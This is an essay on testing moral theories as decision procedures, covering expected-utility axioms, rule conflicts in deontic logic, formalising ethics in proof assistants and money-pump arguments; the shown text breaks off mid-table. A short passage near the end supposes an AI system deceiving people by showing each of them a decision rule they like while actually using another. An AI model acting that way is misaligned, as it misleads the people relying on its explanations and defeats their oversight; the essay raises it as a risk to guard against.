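# Testing whether a moral theory is consistent enough to make decisions

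## What it means to test a moral theory as a decision procedure

A moral theory is a systematic account of which acts are right, which are wrong, and why. The best-known example is classical utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. According to this theory, an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone, than any other act open to the agent. Other theories give independent weight to promises, rights or duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* notes that philosophers disagree about what such theories are for.

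People want moral theories partly for making decisions. A hospital committee may want a rule for allocating organs, and a programmer may want one for a self-driving car. Both need a rule that works even in cases nobody had in mind when writing it. Testing a theory for this use means applying it to descriptions of choices and checking the answers. Some checks use formal conditions, written down by economists and philosophers, that a ranking of options ought to meet whatever values it reflects. A theory can violate these conditions without its supporters noticing. Other checks rest on judgement, because a theory can give a clear answer that people find appalling.

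### Standards of rightness and decision procedures

Critics of utilitarianism have long objected that nobody can work out all the consequences of every act for every person. Bales (1971) replied in *Act-utilitarianism* that such objections confuse a standard of rightness with a decision procedure. A standard of rightness states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can tell in advance that the act qualifies. A decision procedure is a rule that takes a description of a choice and returns what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* compares the standard to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball even though golfers do not calculate forces before a shot. Similarly, total return determines how good a stock purchase is, but the best way to choose may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it.

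The difference matters for testing because a standard may have gaps. Some consequentialists hold that certain values cannot be compared, and accept that some dilemmas therefore have no resolution. They may be right about morality, but a decision procedure with the same gap is defective, because the agent who consults it will do something anyway, even if that is only waiting. If the procedure gives no verdict, the agent will choose by habit or chance. So a decision procedure has to give a usable verdict in every case in its domain, meaning the cases for which somebody relies on it.

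Many philosophers require the moral theory itself to guide decisions. Holly Smith calls this the "Usability Demand": a moral theory is acceptable only if everyone can use it whenever they have a decision to make. Graham (2019), in a review of her book *Making Morality Work*, explains the demand on the grounds that ethics is inherently practical, so a theory that fails to guide people in their actual circumstances must be false. Smith's solution has two tiers, with an account of rightness on top and a ranked set of easier-to-use guides below, such as "Do what your predecessor in office did in similar circumstances." Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, argues that even this falls short, because knowing a moral theory never by itself settles what to do. Hooker writes in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that it can also be problematic to tell people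 to decide by rules while denying that rules play any part in what makes acts right.

We can test a theory without settling these disputes, because anyone who means to act on it has some procedure for doing so, and we can test that procedure. The standard still has a secondary role, since a utilitarian can use it to compare rival procedures by the consequences of adopting them.

### A rescue, written out

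Suppose four people are in the water off a harbour that has one lifeboat. One is clinging to a nearby reef, and the skipper is certain to get there in time. The other three are holding on to a dinghy further out, and the skipper has an even chance of reaching them before they drown. There is no time for both trips.

The skipper has three options. Each leads to one or more outcomes, and each outcome has a probability.

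| Option | Outcomes | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the dinghy | three saved (probability 1/2) or none (1/2) | 1.5 |
| Go to the reef | one saved (certain) | 1 |
| Stay in port | none saved (certain) | 0 |

A theory's ranking of options is the relation "at least as good as" among them. A theory that ranks by the expected number saved (the sum of each possible number saved times its probability) puts the dinghy first and the port last. To get from this ranking to a decision, the skipper also needs a choice rule, such as "take the highest-ranked option" or "take any option that is good enough".

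The difficulty of the test depends on the theory's domain. The test is easier to pass if the theory covers only rescues with one boat and known odds. If it must also cover rescues in which the three in the dinghy ignored a storm warning, or in which the skipper's daughter is on the reef, the number saved may no longer adequately describe an outcome.

### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on the ranking of lotteries. A lottery is any option that yields outcomes with known probabilities, such as the trip to the dinghy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the conditions for a person's preferences, but they apply equally to a moral ranking. Below, A ≿ B means "A is at least as good as B", A ~ B means "A and B are equally good", and {pA, (1−p)B} is a lottery that gives A with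 probability p and otherwise B.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: if A ≿ B, then for any C and any p, {pA, (1−p)C} ≿ {pB, (1−p)C}.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then there is some p for which {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B.

Independence means that adding the same chance of the same outcome to two options does not reverse their order. If the lifeboat's engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on either trip, with the same result, that chance should not affect which trip ranks higher. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

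Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a theorem about rankings of all the lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. Such a ranking meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). EU(L) is the expected value of u in lottery L, which is the sum of p × u(outcome) over the outcomes of L, where p is the probability of each outcome. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, so any other function that represents the ranking this way has the form a·u + b, with a greater than 0.

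We derive the utilities from the theory's ranking. In the harbour example, we set u(none saved) = 0 and u(three saved) = 1, then vary the skipper's chance of reaching the dinghy until the theory ranks the two trips as equal. If they tie at a chance of 1/3, then u(one saved) = 1/3, and multiplying by three gives the scale 0, 1, 3, which counts the lives saved. A theory that gives a lot of weight to saving at least one person might put the tie at 1/2, which gives u(one saved) = 1/2. Both theories satisfy every axiom, but they rank the trips differently when the chance is between 1/3 and 1/2.

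The theorem implies that a theory satisfies all four conditions if it assigns each outcome a fixed number and ranks options by expected value. If a theory breaks any of them, no adjustment of weights will turn it into a theory of that form.

It is debatable whether a good theory must satisfy all four conditions. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different, as in the encyclopedia's example of making two more people literate or letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that one could fill the gaps without breaking the other conditions. That is a reasonable requirement for a person's opinions, but a decision procedure has to fill the gap when the case arises. Continuity fits how many people act, since they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill despite the small risk of being killed, even though they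 say that no chance of winning $10 would justify any risk to their life.

A famous challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a draw from 100 tickets, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is removed from both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. Independence rules out the switch, because the change affects only tickets on which both options pay the same. A moral theory that gives special weight to being certain of saving someone can produce the same kind of switch, and its defenders may not regard that as a mistake.

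### Three ways to fail

A theory fails most plainly as a decision procedure when its commands contradict each other. Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, treat an ethical principle as a function that takes the set of available plans and returns the permitted ones. In their example, a robot in an occupied building that is on fire can evacuate the employees, put out the fire or call the fire department, in various orders. The employees get hurt unless the robot evacuates them at once, and the damage to the building grows for as long as the fire burns. If injury and damage both count as harms, a principle against causing new harm permits five plans, all of which begin with evacuation. A principle requiring the removal of existing harm also permits five, all of which begin with putting out the fire. Combined,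 the two principles permit no plan. Limarga and colleagues accept that a principle may return an empty set, which is reasonable for classifying plans but leaves the robot with no permitted plan to choose.

An incoherent ranking is harder to spot, because each verdict may look sensible by itself. A triage rule might compare patients two at a time by whichever difference stands out most. Ann goes before Bea because Ann's injuries are worse, Bea goes before Cal because Bea is younger, and Cal goes before Ann because Cal has waited longer. The rule works for any two of these patients, but when all three are waiting, none of them ranks highest, so the instruction "treat the highest-ranked patient first" can't be followed.

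The last way a theory can fail is by giving a coherent but unacceptable verdict. The standard example is Transplant, in which a surgeon can secretly kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. If the details are filled in suitably, classical utilitarianism implies that the surgeon ought to do it, which most people find abominable. Some utilitarians accept the verdict and say that intuitions formed in normal situations are a poor guide to such a strange one. A critic can prove a contradiction or a cycle from the theory's own text, but calling a verdict unacceptable requires a judgment that the theory's defender may not share.

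No amount of formal testing removes the need for that judgement. Consider this theory:

1. The value of an outcome is the number of people who die in it.
2. Choose the option with the highest expected value.

Staying in port has a value of 4, going to the reef 3, and going to the dinghy 2.5, so the lifeboat stays in port. Because the theory ranks options by the expected value of a numerical scale, it satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It also never contradicts itself. Any theory that passes can be reversed the same way, by multiplying its scale by −1, and the reversed theory passes too.

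Decision theorists acknowledge that consistency does not settle which values to adopt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. Researchers who apply formal methods to AI acknowledge the same limit. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for building checkable ethical properties into AI systems, concludes that such properties cannot determine which ethics a society ought to choose, though they can make a chosen one testable. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of moral consistency in language models, likewise separates whether an agent applies its framework coherently from which framework it should adopt.

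### The ethics calculator

Sean Sweeney, a ceramic engineering researcher by training who posts on the forum LessWrong as sweenesm, has tried to test a whole moral theory this way. Working alone and unpaid, he set out to build an "ethics calculator" that could guide an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can do. His first post on it, *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, was online by January 2024. He posted a longer *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator to Align an AGI to* on 12 March that year.

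The calculator is broadly utilitarian. It recommends the option with the greatest expected long-term value, where value means support for life and for net "positive" experiences, and it also counts the effects of upholding or violating rights. Sweeney lists the basic ways an act can build or destroy value. By March he had 55, including someone dying, defacing property, "errors of thought" and the death of a plant. More complicated acts are combinations of these. Arson, for instance, involves at least damage to property, a violation of property rights, going against one's conscience and setting a bad example. Sweeney gave each basic effect a numerical weight, chosen by "feel" to match his own intuitions, though the right to life later got its own formula. The program adds up the weights for each option and compares the totals.

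The last step is to run the calculation over a wide range of situations and look for "crazy" recommendations. Sweeney knew of no earlier study that had checked an ethical framework's quantitative predictions in this way, and he thought that having to assign numbers was perhaps the most stringent test a framework could face. His first example of a crazy result was a recommendation to kill everyone in order to make as many paper clips as possible. The March post has three more:

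- killing or imprisoning millions of members of an ethnic or religious group to prevent likely future conflicts;
- forbidding anyone to have more children, because life involves suffering;
- having a self-driving car always sacrifice its passenger to save a pedestrian, even one who deliberately jumped into traffic.

Sweeney's objection to the last one is that people could then commit murder by jumping in front of the cars of people they disliked. He says these results seem to go against "the norms of our times", which is a modest standard. Some philosophers defend the view that having children is wrong.

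These verdicts are all unacceptable, but none of them is an inconsistency. Sweeney's first post equates the two, describing recommendations as "self-consistent, i.e., they don't yield any 'crazy' results". A program that adds up weights and picks the largest total will not produce a cycle as long as an option's total does not depend on the alternatives. One of Sweeney's rules makes the total depend on them, because it leaves out harms that the people affected would not want counted. In his example, flipping a switch kills one person, and not flipping it pinches everyone in the world. Many people would waive their pinch to save a life but might not waive it to save a building, so the badness of pinching everyone varies with the alternative. This makes a cycle possible, and a search for shocking verdicts could easily miss it.

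The project is better evidence about how to design such a test than about how well any theory does on one. The first post reports no wildly counterintuitive results, but Sweeney had tried only what he calls a very limited number of scenarios. In March some of the equations were still placeholders, and he told readers not to trust the program's outputs. One reader complained that the code was a set of suggestively named variables with nothing to connect them to reality.

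In *Creating a Conscience Calculator to Guard-Rail an AGI* (August 2024), Sweeney thought through his decision procedure and noticed that if the weight on his conscience was finite, his rule would require him to torture one person whenever that brought enough happy people into existence. He rejected this conclusion and began work on a different design, modelled on conscience.

He acknowledged early on that the project might be impossible. In the first post, he called it unlikely that all our ethical intuitions are logically consistent. In the March update, he listed as one of the approach's weaknesses that there may be no mathematically consistent framework that matches even carefully examined intuitions. For some sets of requirements, impossibility theorems show that no theory can meet them all.

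## Writing the theory down so that it can be tested

Sweeney could test his ethics calculator because he had written his theory as a program. Most moral theories exist only as prose, which can leave open what counts as an option, which rule takes priority when two conflict, and what an agent should do after breaking one. Somebody has to settle these points before the theory can be tested, and their choices can determine whether it passes.

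### How finely to describe the options

A dinner guest can take the only apple in the fruit basket or go without. She takes nothing, out of politeness, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Call taking nothing x, taking the first apple y and taking the other apple z. The guest picks x from the menu {x, y} but y from the menu {x, y, z}.

The polite guest's choices break a standard consistency condition, though few people would call her confused. The condition, which Limarga and colleagues call Chernoff, requires that an option acceptable on a long menu stay acceptable on any shorter menu that still includes it. All five of the ethical principles they encoded for their robot meet it.

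The example comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused" in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993). He argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He does not want to abolish the conditions, and in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (Sen 2012) he accepts that there are still pragmatic reasons for using them. In another of his examples, someone would rather have tea at an acquaintance's house than stay at home, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because they learn something about the acquaintance from the longer menu.

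One response is to include the menu in the description of each option. Taking the last apple is then a different option from taking one of two, so the Chernoff condition does not apply to the guest's choices. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) keeps the options as they are and states the norm separately, as a list of forbidden pairs of menu and option. For the apples, the list has one entry, which forbids choosing y from {x, y}. A choice is rational if it is at least as good as everything on the menu that the norm does not forbid. The guest can therefore prefer an apple to no apple on every menu, even though the norm forbids her from taking the last one.

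This format suits moral theories that combine a ranking with prohibitions. But Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of prohibitions that leaves at least one option on each menu. Someone writing down a theory could therefore forbid everything on each menu except what he wants to choose, and then any choices would count as rational.

Redescribing the options can empty the test in the same way, as the philosopher John Broome pointed out. His character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, since he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay in. The cycle disappears if "home" is really two options, one cowardly and one not. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows that the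 trick works on any cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A:

1. Split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C".
2. Rank "A when the alternative is B" first, then B, then C, then "A when the alternative is C".

The chain no longer returns to its start. In the triage example, "Ann rather than Bea" comes first, then Bea, then Cal, then "Ann rather than Cal". But a nurse with all three patients in front of her still doesn't know whom to treat first.

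An author can go further and label every option with its whole menu, so that no option appears on two menus. Consistency conditions compare a theory's verdicts about the same option on different menus. With these labels there are no such verdicts to compare, so any theory that picks something from each menu passes.

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If turning down the mountains is cowardly, and this makes staying at home worse, Maurice may treat staying at home after turning them down as a separate outcome from staying at home otherwise. Filipović contrasts him with an investor who wants only a high return, yet likes Fiat shares when the alternative is Renault and hates them when it is Volkswagen. By Broome's standard, the investor's cyclic preferences are presumably a real fault.

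The remedy brings value judgements into what was supposed to be a formal test. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome raised this problem against moderate Humeanism, the view that no preference is irrational by itself and only certain combinations are. The philosopher James Dreier tried to rescue the view by asking about hypothetical preferences, such as whether Maurice would prefer an evening at home to mountaineering if there were nothing cowardly about staying home. If he would, Dreier counts his preferences as consistent.

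Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies with the example of Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice, but because she feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She fails Dreier's question, although her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. Filipović adds that the investor could pass Dreier's question. He also finds Broome's standard circular in hard cases. For example, Maurice might feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains he had just refused to climb. Whether that feeling makes staying at home a different outcome depends on whether he may rationally care about it, which was the original question. Filipović would rather leave the options coarsely described and accept that transitivity does not apply in every domain.

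These objections matter less for a moral theory than for a general theory of rational choice, since a moral theory is supposed to contain value judgements. A tester can ask the theory's author to list the features that make options better or worse, and then treat two options as different only if they differ in one of those features. A classical utilitarian's list contains only pleasure and pain, so treating Ann is the same option whoever else is waiting, as long as nobody's feelings change. A theory that also counts cowardice, insults and broken promises distinguishes more options, which makes it harder to show that its rankings form a cycle.

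The author has to write the list before seeing the results. Splitting Sweeney's pinch is reasonable, because a pinch people would gladly accept to save a life is plausibly a smaller harm than one they would resent. Adding "compared with Cal" to the list after the triage rule has failed only hides the failure.

### When a set of rules is consistent

According to the summary on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) by the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus counts a set of principles as consistent if people can obey all of them in some possible world. Suppose the harbour has a code that requires the lifeboat to answer every distress call immediately. If two calls come in together from opposite directions, the skipper cannot obey the code, but it is still consistent by this definition because there is a possible world in which calls never overlap.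 The rules "always keep the boat in port" and "always keep the boat at sea" are inconsistent, because no possible world allows both.

Marcus wanted to show that a person can face a real moral dilemma, and appropriately feel guilty about it, even when nothing is wrong with the moral code. Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross had all tried to show that their systems excluded genuine dilemmas. McConnell (1978) reports in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* that some philosophers were arguing the opposite by the late 1970s.

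Her definition may be right for moral codes, but it is too weak for a decision procedure. "Answer every distress call" and "never leave port" are consistent by her standard, because in some possible world nobody ever calls. For a decision procedure, every case in its domain must have at least one option that obeys all the rules. *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) calls a case with no acceptable decision an impasse, and a tester should look for impasses.

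Giving an agent more options can create an impasse. The combined harm principle of Limarga and colleagues forbids only harms that some available plan would avoid, and it left their robot with no permitted plan. Without its extinguisher, the robot could not prevent the damage to the building, so the principle would no longer forbid that damage and would permit evacuation.

Permissions need checking too. *Normative Inconsistency* (Payette, 2017) draws on an older test by the logician Georg Henrik von Wright, which requires each permission to be compatible with the obligations. A code that requires the skipper to stay sober on duty and permits him to drink at any time would fail this test, even though he can obey the code by never drinking.

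### How a conflict spreads

Conflicting rules do more damage once a computer starts reasoning from them. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its standard version writes OA for "it ought to be that A", and adds three principles to ordinary logic:

- If A is a theorem of logic, then OA.
- If O(A → B) and OA, then OB.
- OA and O¬A are never both true.

Let A be "the boat goes north". The northern call gives OA. The southern call requires the boat to go south, and therefore not north, so it gives O¬A. Together, OA and O¬A contradict the third principle, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence.

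Dropping the third principle to make room for dilemmas does not help much, because the other two still allow this derivation, where B can be anything:

1. OA (the northern call)
2. O¬A (the southern call)
3. A → (¬A → B) (a theorem of ordinary logic)
4. O(A → (¬A → B)) (from 3)
5. O(¬A → B) (from 1 and 4)
6. OB (from 2 and 5)

If B is "the skipper sinks the boat", he now has both a duty to sink it and a duty not to. Given a dilemma, a program that reasons this way can prove that every act and every omission is obligatory.

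One way to handle conflicting rules is to weaken the logic. Another is to treat the rules as what W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. The author then has to say which duty is weightier in every pair that can conflict.

The logic can add strange duties even without a conflict. In the 1940s, the legal philosopher Alf Ross noticed that "you ought to send the letter" implies "you ought to send the letter or burn it". This doesn't lead to a contradiction, but a tester who finds an odd duty in a program's output should check whether it comes from the moral theory or from the logic.

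### Duties that arise after a breach

Many duties apply only to people who have already done something wrong, such as duties to apologise or pay compensation. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic handles them badly. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, a paper on the logic of such duties, uses a version like this:

1. Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother.
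2. It ought to be that if she buys the ticket, she calls to say she is coming.
3. If she does not buy the ticket, she ought not to call to say she is coming.
4. She does not buy the ticket.

Someone could truthfully say all four sentences, but they lead to a contradiction when written in symbols this way. Let b stand for buying and c for calling. The first two sentences become Ob and O(b → c), which together give Oc. The last two become ¬b → O¬c and ¬b, which give O¬c. So Arabella ought to call and ought not to call, and any statement can be derived from that contradiction.

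Rewriting the second or third sentence avoids the contradiction but loses the sentence's meaning. All four English sentences seemed to add something new, but in either rewriting one of them follows from another. If the third becomes O(¬b → ¬c), it follows from the first alone. So does O(¬b → c), which means that she ought to call if she doesn't buy the ticket. If the second becomes b → Oc, it follows from the fourth, which states that she does not buy the ticket.

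A common solution is a conditional "ought". O(c | b) means that in the best situations where b is true, c is true as well. The author then has to rank the situations, for example like this:

| Rank | Ticket | Call |
|---|---|---|
| Best | buys | calls |
| Second | buys | does not call |
| Third | does not buy | does not call |
| Worst | does not buy | calls |

In the best situation overall, Arabella buys the ticket. In the best situation where she buys it, she calls, and in the best situation where she doesn't buy it, she doesn't call. All three duties hold, and her failure to buy the ticket contradicts none of them.

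Arabella still needs to know what to do now. If the logic allows her to infer both that she ought to call, because she ought to buy a ticket, and that she ought not to call, because she hasn't bought one, the conflict returns. The system in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* attaches actual duties to times and derives them from conditional duties only in certain circumstances. On a natural reading, as long as Arabella can still buy a ticket, she ought to buy one and call. Once the last train has sold out, she ought not to call. A test set should include cases from before and after the train sells out, because a theory tested only on agents who fulfil their duties may not give coherent guidance for agents who don't.

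### Letting a computer look for conflicts

Running checks like these by computer requires translating the theory into formulas, and a vague word can be translated in several ways. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier translated the doctrine of double effect in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*. The doctrine allows an act with bad effects if the act is not bad in itself, the bad effects are neither the aim nor the means, and they are proportional to the good ones. The paper gives two definitions of "proportional". The "democratic" definition requires each bad effect to be proportional to some good effect, while the "elitist" definition requires only that each good effect have at least one bad effect proportional to it.

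They try both on Sam, who is tempted to steal a candy. He would accept feeling guilty in exchange for the candy, but not the punishment that would follow. Stealing is therefore proportional by the elitist definition and disproportionate by the democratic one. Killing the seller is disproportionate by both, since going to jail and never having candy again are each too bad to accept for a candy. But the elitist definition has a flaw. If Sam would also feel the same acceptable guilt about the killing, that one bad effect is enough to make the killing proportional. The doctrine would still forbid the killing as bad in itself, but the proportionality rule would no longer rule it out.

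Translating utilitarianism raises similar questions. Limarga and colleagues applied three versions to the burning building, all of which are utilitarianism in their sense. The first valued only the number of uninjured employees and permitted five plans, all starting with evacuation. The second also valued putting out the fire and permitted four plans, two of which started with fighting the fire. The third put safety strictly ahead of the building, which left two plans, both starting with evacuation and then putting out the fire.

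Once the formulas exist, a person can write definitions and proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Isabelle, one of the best known, comes with a model finder called Nitpick, which searches small imaginary worlds for one where all the axioms are true. Given "the boat answers every call at once" and "the boat is in one place at a time", a model finder can return a world with no calls in it. This shows that the axioms are consistent in Marcus's sense, but it doesn't help the skipper. The tester should add a third axiom saying that two calls arrive at once from different places. No world fits all three, and the proof assistant can derive a contradiction. If a model finder fails to find a small world that fits a set of axioms, they may still be consistent, since a larger world might work.

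It makes sense to check that the axioms are consistent before proving anything else. Inconsistent axioms imply every statement, so a computer-checked proof that a theory forbids murder is worthless if the same axioms also imply that murder is required.

Lavanya Singh used Isabelle to formalise Kant's ethics in *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022). Under Kant's Formula of Universal Law, people should act only on maxims that they could will everyone to follow. Singh writes a maxim as a combination of circumstances, act and goal, and builds the formula on a logic with conditional "oughts". She follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading, in which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone adopted the maxim. Making a false promise to get a loan fails because nobody would lend if everyone did it. Singh also wrote tests for properties that Kantian ethics ought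 to have, and used them to compare her version with simpler ones.

Alan Gewirth's moral theory is well suited to formalization because he presented it as a proof. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value their own freedom and well-being, must claim a right to both, and must therefore grant the same right to every other agent. He called the result the principle of generic consistency. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) proposed turning the argument into a formally verified proof, to show that any artificial agent able to reason and act on purposes would contradict itself by violating the principle. In 2018, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle and verified a version of it.

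Kornai saw that a proof would not be enough, because an artificial agent might not recognise humans as agents that the principle protects, or might tolerate the contradiction, as people often do. Somebody must also decide whether the formulas express what Kant or Gewirth meant, which a proof assistant can't check.

### Requirements that verdicts do not reveal

Abramowitz and Mattei show that black-box testing, which means giving a theory many cases and looking only at its verdicts, cannot confirm that the theory meets every requirement. They describe a decision as a case x, a rule f and an outcome y, where y = f(x). A requirement divides decisions into those that obey it and those that violate it. Some requirements can be checked from x and y alone, such as the requirement that the outcome be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative would be better for someone and worse for nobody.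 Checking that the rule is Pareto-efficient also requires looking at f, because a bad rule can produce a Pareto-optimal outcome by luck, while an efficient rule must produce one in every case, including cases that never come up.

Suppose the skipper's private rule is to go wherever his daughter is. One night she is on the dinghy with two other people, and he goes there. An impartial skipper might have done the same, so this one case doesn't show that he was partial. Another test, with his daughter alone on the reef, would show it.

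More cases help to identify the rule, but not the requirement behind it. The two Pareto requirements allow exactly the same outcomes in every case, so a list of approved outcomes fits both equally well. Abramowitz and Mattei conclude that a model trained only on pairs of cases and outcomes cannot learn to tell such requirements apart, even if it is trained on every possible case. The difference appears when somebody uses the requirements to judge a decision, because the lucky bad rule satisfies one and violates the other.

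Abramowitz and Mattei's framework also has a limitation, because it treats two rules as different only if they give different outcomes in some case. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who charges fair prices from duty with one who does it because honesty is good for business. If both would charge the same prices in every possible case, they have the same rule under this definition. A theory that judges people by their motives therefore has to include the motive in the description of the case.

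Requirements about rules can also defeat themselves. Suppose a hospital's policy is to use the sickest-first rule on ordinary days and the most-lives rule in disasters. A hospital that follows this policy uses neither rule, because each rule covers both ordinary days and disasters. It uses a third rule, which switches between the two. Abramowitz and Mattei call this the decision-evaluation paradox, and their example is a voting method that switches between two others. They prove that the paradox cannot arise for a requirement that concerns only the rule, or only the case and the outcome. The hospital can avoid it by writing down the switching rule as a single rule and requiring that.

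Because different rules can produce the same outcome, an AI system can also deceive people about which rule it uses. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule of a certain kind can satisfy three particular conditions together. Suppose three people each insist on a different two of them. Abramowitz and Mattei report that, for every set of votes, there is an outcome that three different rules would all produce, one acceptable to each person. An AI system could show each person the rule they like and appear to agree with everyone, while using a fourth. People may discover the deception only when a later decision forces the system to change its explanation. A tester can guard against this by getting the rule in writing first and checking every later verdict against it.

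## Checking that the ranking has no cycles

Once a rule is written down, a tester can check whether its comparisons ever form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The transitivity axiom rules this out, and people rely on it whenever they narrow down a choice by comparing two options at a time. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, describes a buyer choosing among seven cars who test-drives two, discards the worse one, and compares the better one with the next car until only one is left. These six comparisons identify the best car only if no discarded car is better than the final winner.

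This shortcut fails for the triage rule that puts Ann before Bea, Bea before Cal, and Cal before Ann. If the nurse compares Ann with Bea first, Ann wins but then loses to Cal, so Cal is treated first. If she starts with Bea and Cal, Ann is treated first, and if she starts with Cal and Ann, Bea is. The patient left out of the first comparison always wins, so who gets treated first depends on the order of the charts on the nurse's desk.

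### The money pump

The best-known argument against cycles is that they let other people drain an agent's money. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces it to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes about a man choosing between academic posts. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells a version with a corrupt dean and three contracts:

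- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige costs him only a little salary. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. He starts with A, and the dean makes him three offers.

1. For $20, he can swap A for C. He prefers C, so he pays.
2. For another $20, he can swap C for B. He prefers B, so he pays.
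3. For another $20, he can swap B for A. He prefers A, so he pays.

He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. A moral theory can have the same problem. If an aid agency's theory ranks three programmes in a cycle, the agency could spend part of its budget on each switch and end up running its original programme with less money.

Refusing to pay doesn't help the agent much. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers C to A must prefer it by some margin, so some payment, perhaps only a penny, must be worth making for the swap. Instead of money, the agent could give up a small amount of anything else they care about.

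Planning ahead works better. Suppose the candidate knows in advance what the dean will offer, and only the last swap costs anything. At the third offer he would swap B for A⁻ (contract A minus the payment), since he likes A enough to pay for it. Accepting the second offer would therefore mean giving up C for A⁻, and he prefers C. So he takes the first swap, refuses the second and keeps C without paying.

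Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this pump, and describes another in which the dean asks for the money first. The dean makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as the candidate accepts one:

1. Pay a small sum and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

The candidate again reasons backwards. At the third offer he would take C, so refusing the second offer would leave him with C. He prefers B to C, so he would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave him with B. He prefers A⁻ to B, so he accepts the first offer and pays, although he knew from the start that he could keep A for free by refusing all three. If small payments never change his preferences, a longer series of offers can make him pay over $1,000,000.

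Backward reasoning sometimes depends on the doubtful assumption that people will trust themselves to choose rationally even after they have made a mistake. Gustafsson's argument for this pump doesn't need that assumption, because the choice that backward reasoning leads to at every step ends the dealings.

The candidate might instead resolve in advance to refuse every offer, and stick to that plan. Gustafsson replies that when the candidate holds A and is offered C in the third trade, refusing would mean choosing against his own preference for C. If adopting the plan makes him stop preferring C, he has escaped by giving up his cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, agrees that rationality doesn't require people to be so resolute, but also questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational.

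This reply is easier to defend for a moral theory than for the candidate, because the theory may treat keeping a commitment as valuable in itself. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake, but people who take promises seriously may disagree. If the theory's author disagrees, commitments belong on the list of morally relevant features that the author writes before testing begins.

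The rarity of corrupt deans doesn't make cyclic preferences rational. Gustafsson holds that whether someone's preferences are rational can't depend on whom they happen to meet. Cycles also cause problems for a decision procedure when nobody is trying to exploit it, as when the triage nurse's verdict depended on the order of her charts.

### Whether "better than" can cycle

Broome (1993) calls the transitivity of "better than" "a fact of logic" in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*. He thinks the same holds for every comparative. If Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cal, we know that Ann is taller than Cal without measuring them. On this view, a theory that ranks A as better than B, B as better than C, and C as better than A must contain a mistake, whatever the reasons for its rankings. But many decision procedures never use the word "better". The triage rule only states whom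 to treat first, so logic alone doesn't guarantee that it is free of cycles.

Temkin and the philosopher Stuart Rachels have argued that even betterness may cycle. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, gives one of Rachels's examples, a series of lives that are alike except for the pain in them:

| Life | Duration of pain | Intensity of pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | excruciating agony |
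| B | 2 years | slightly less than in A |
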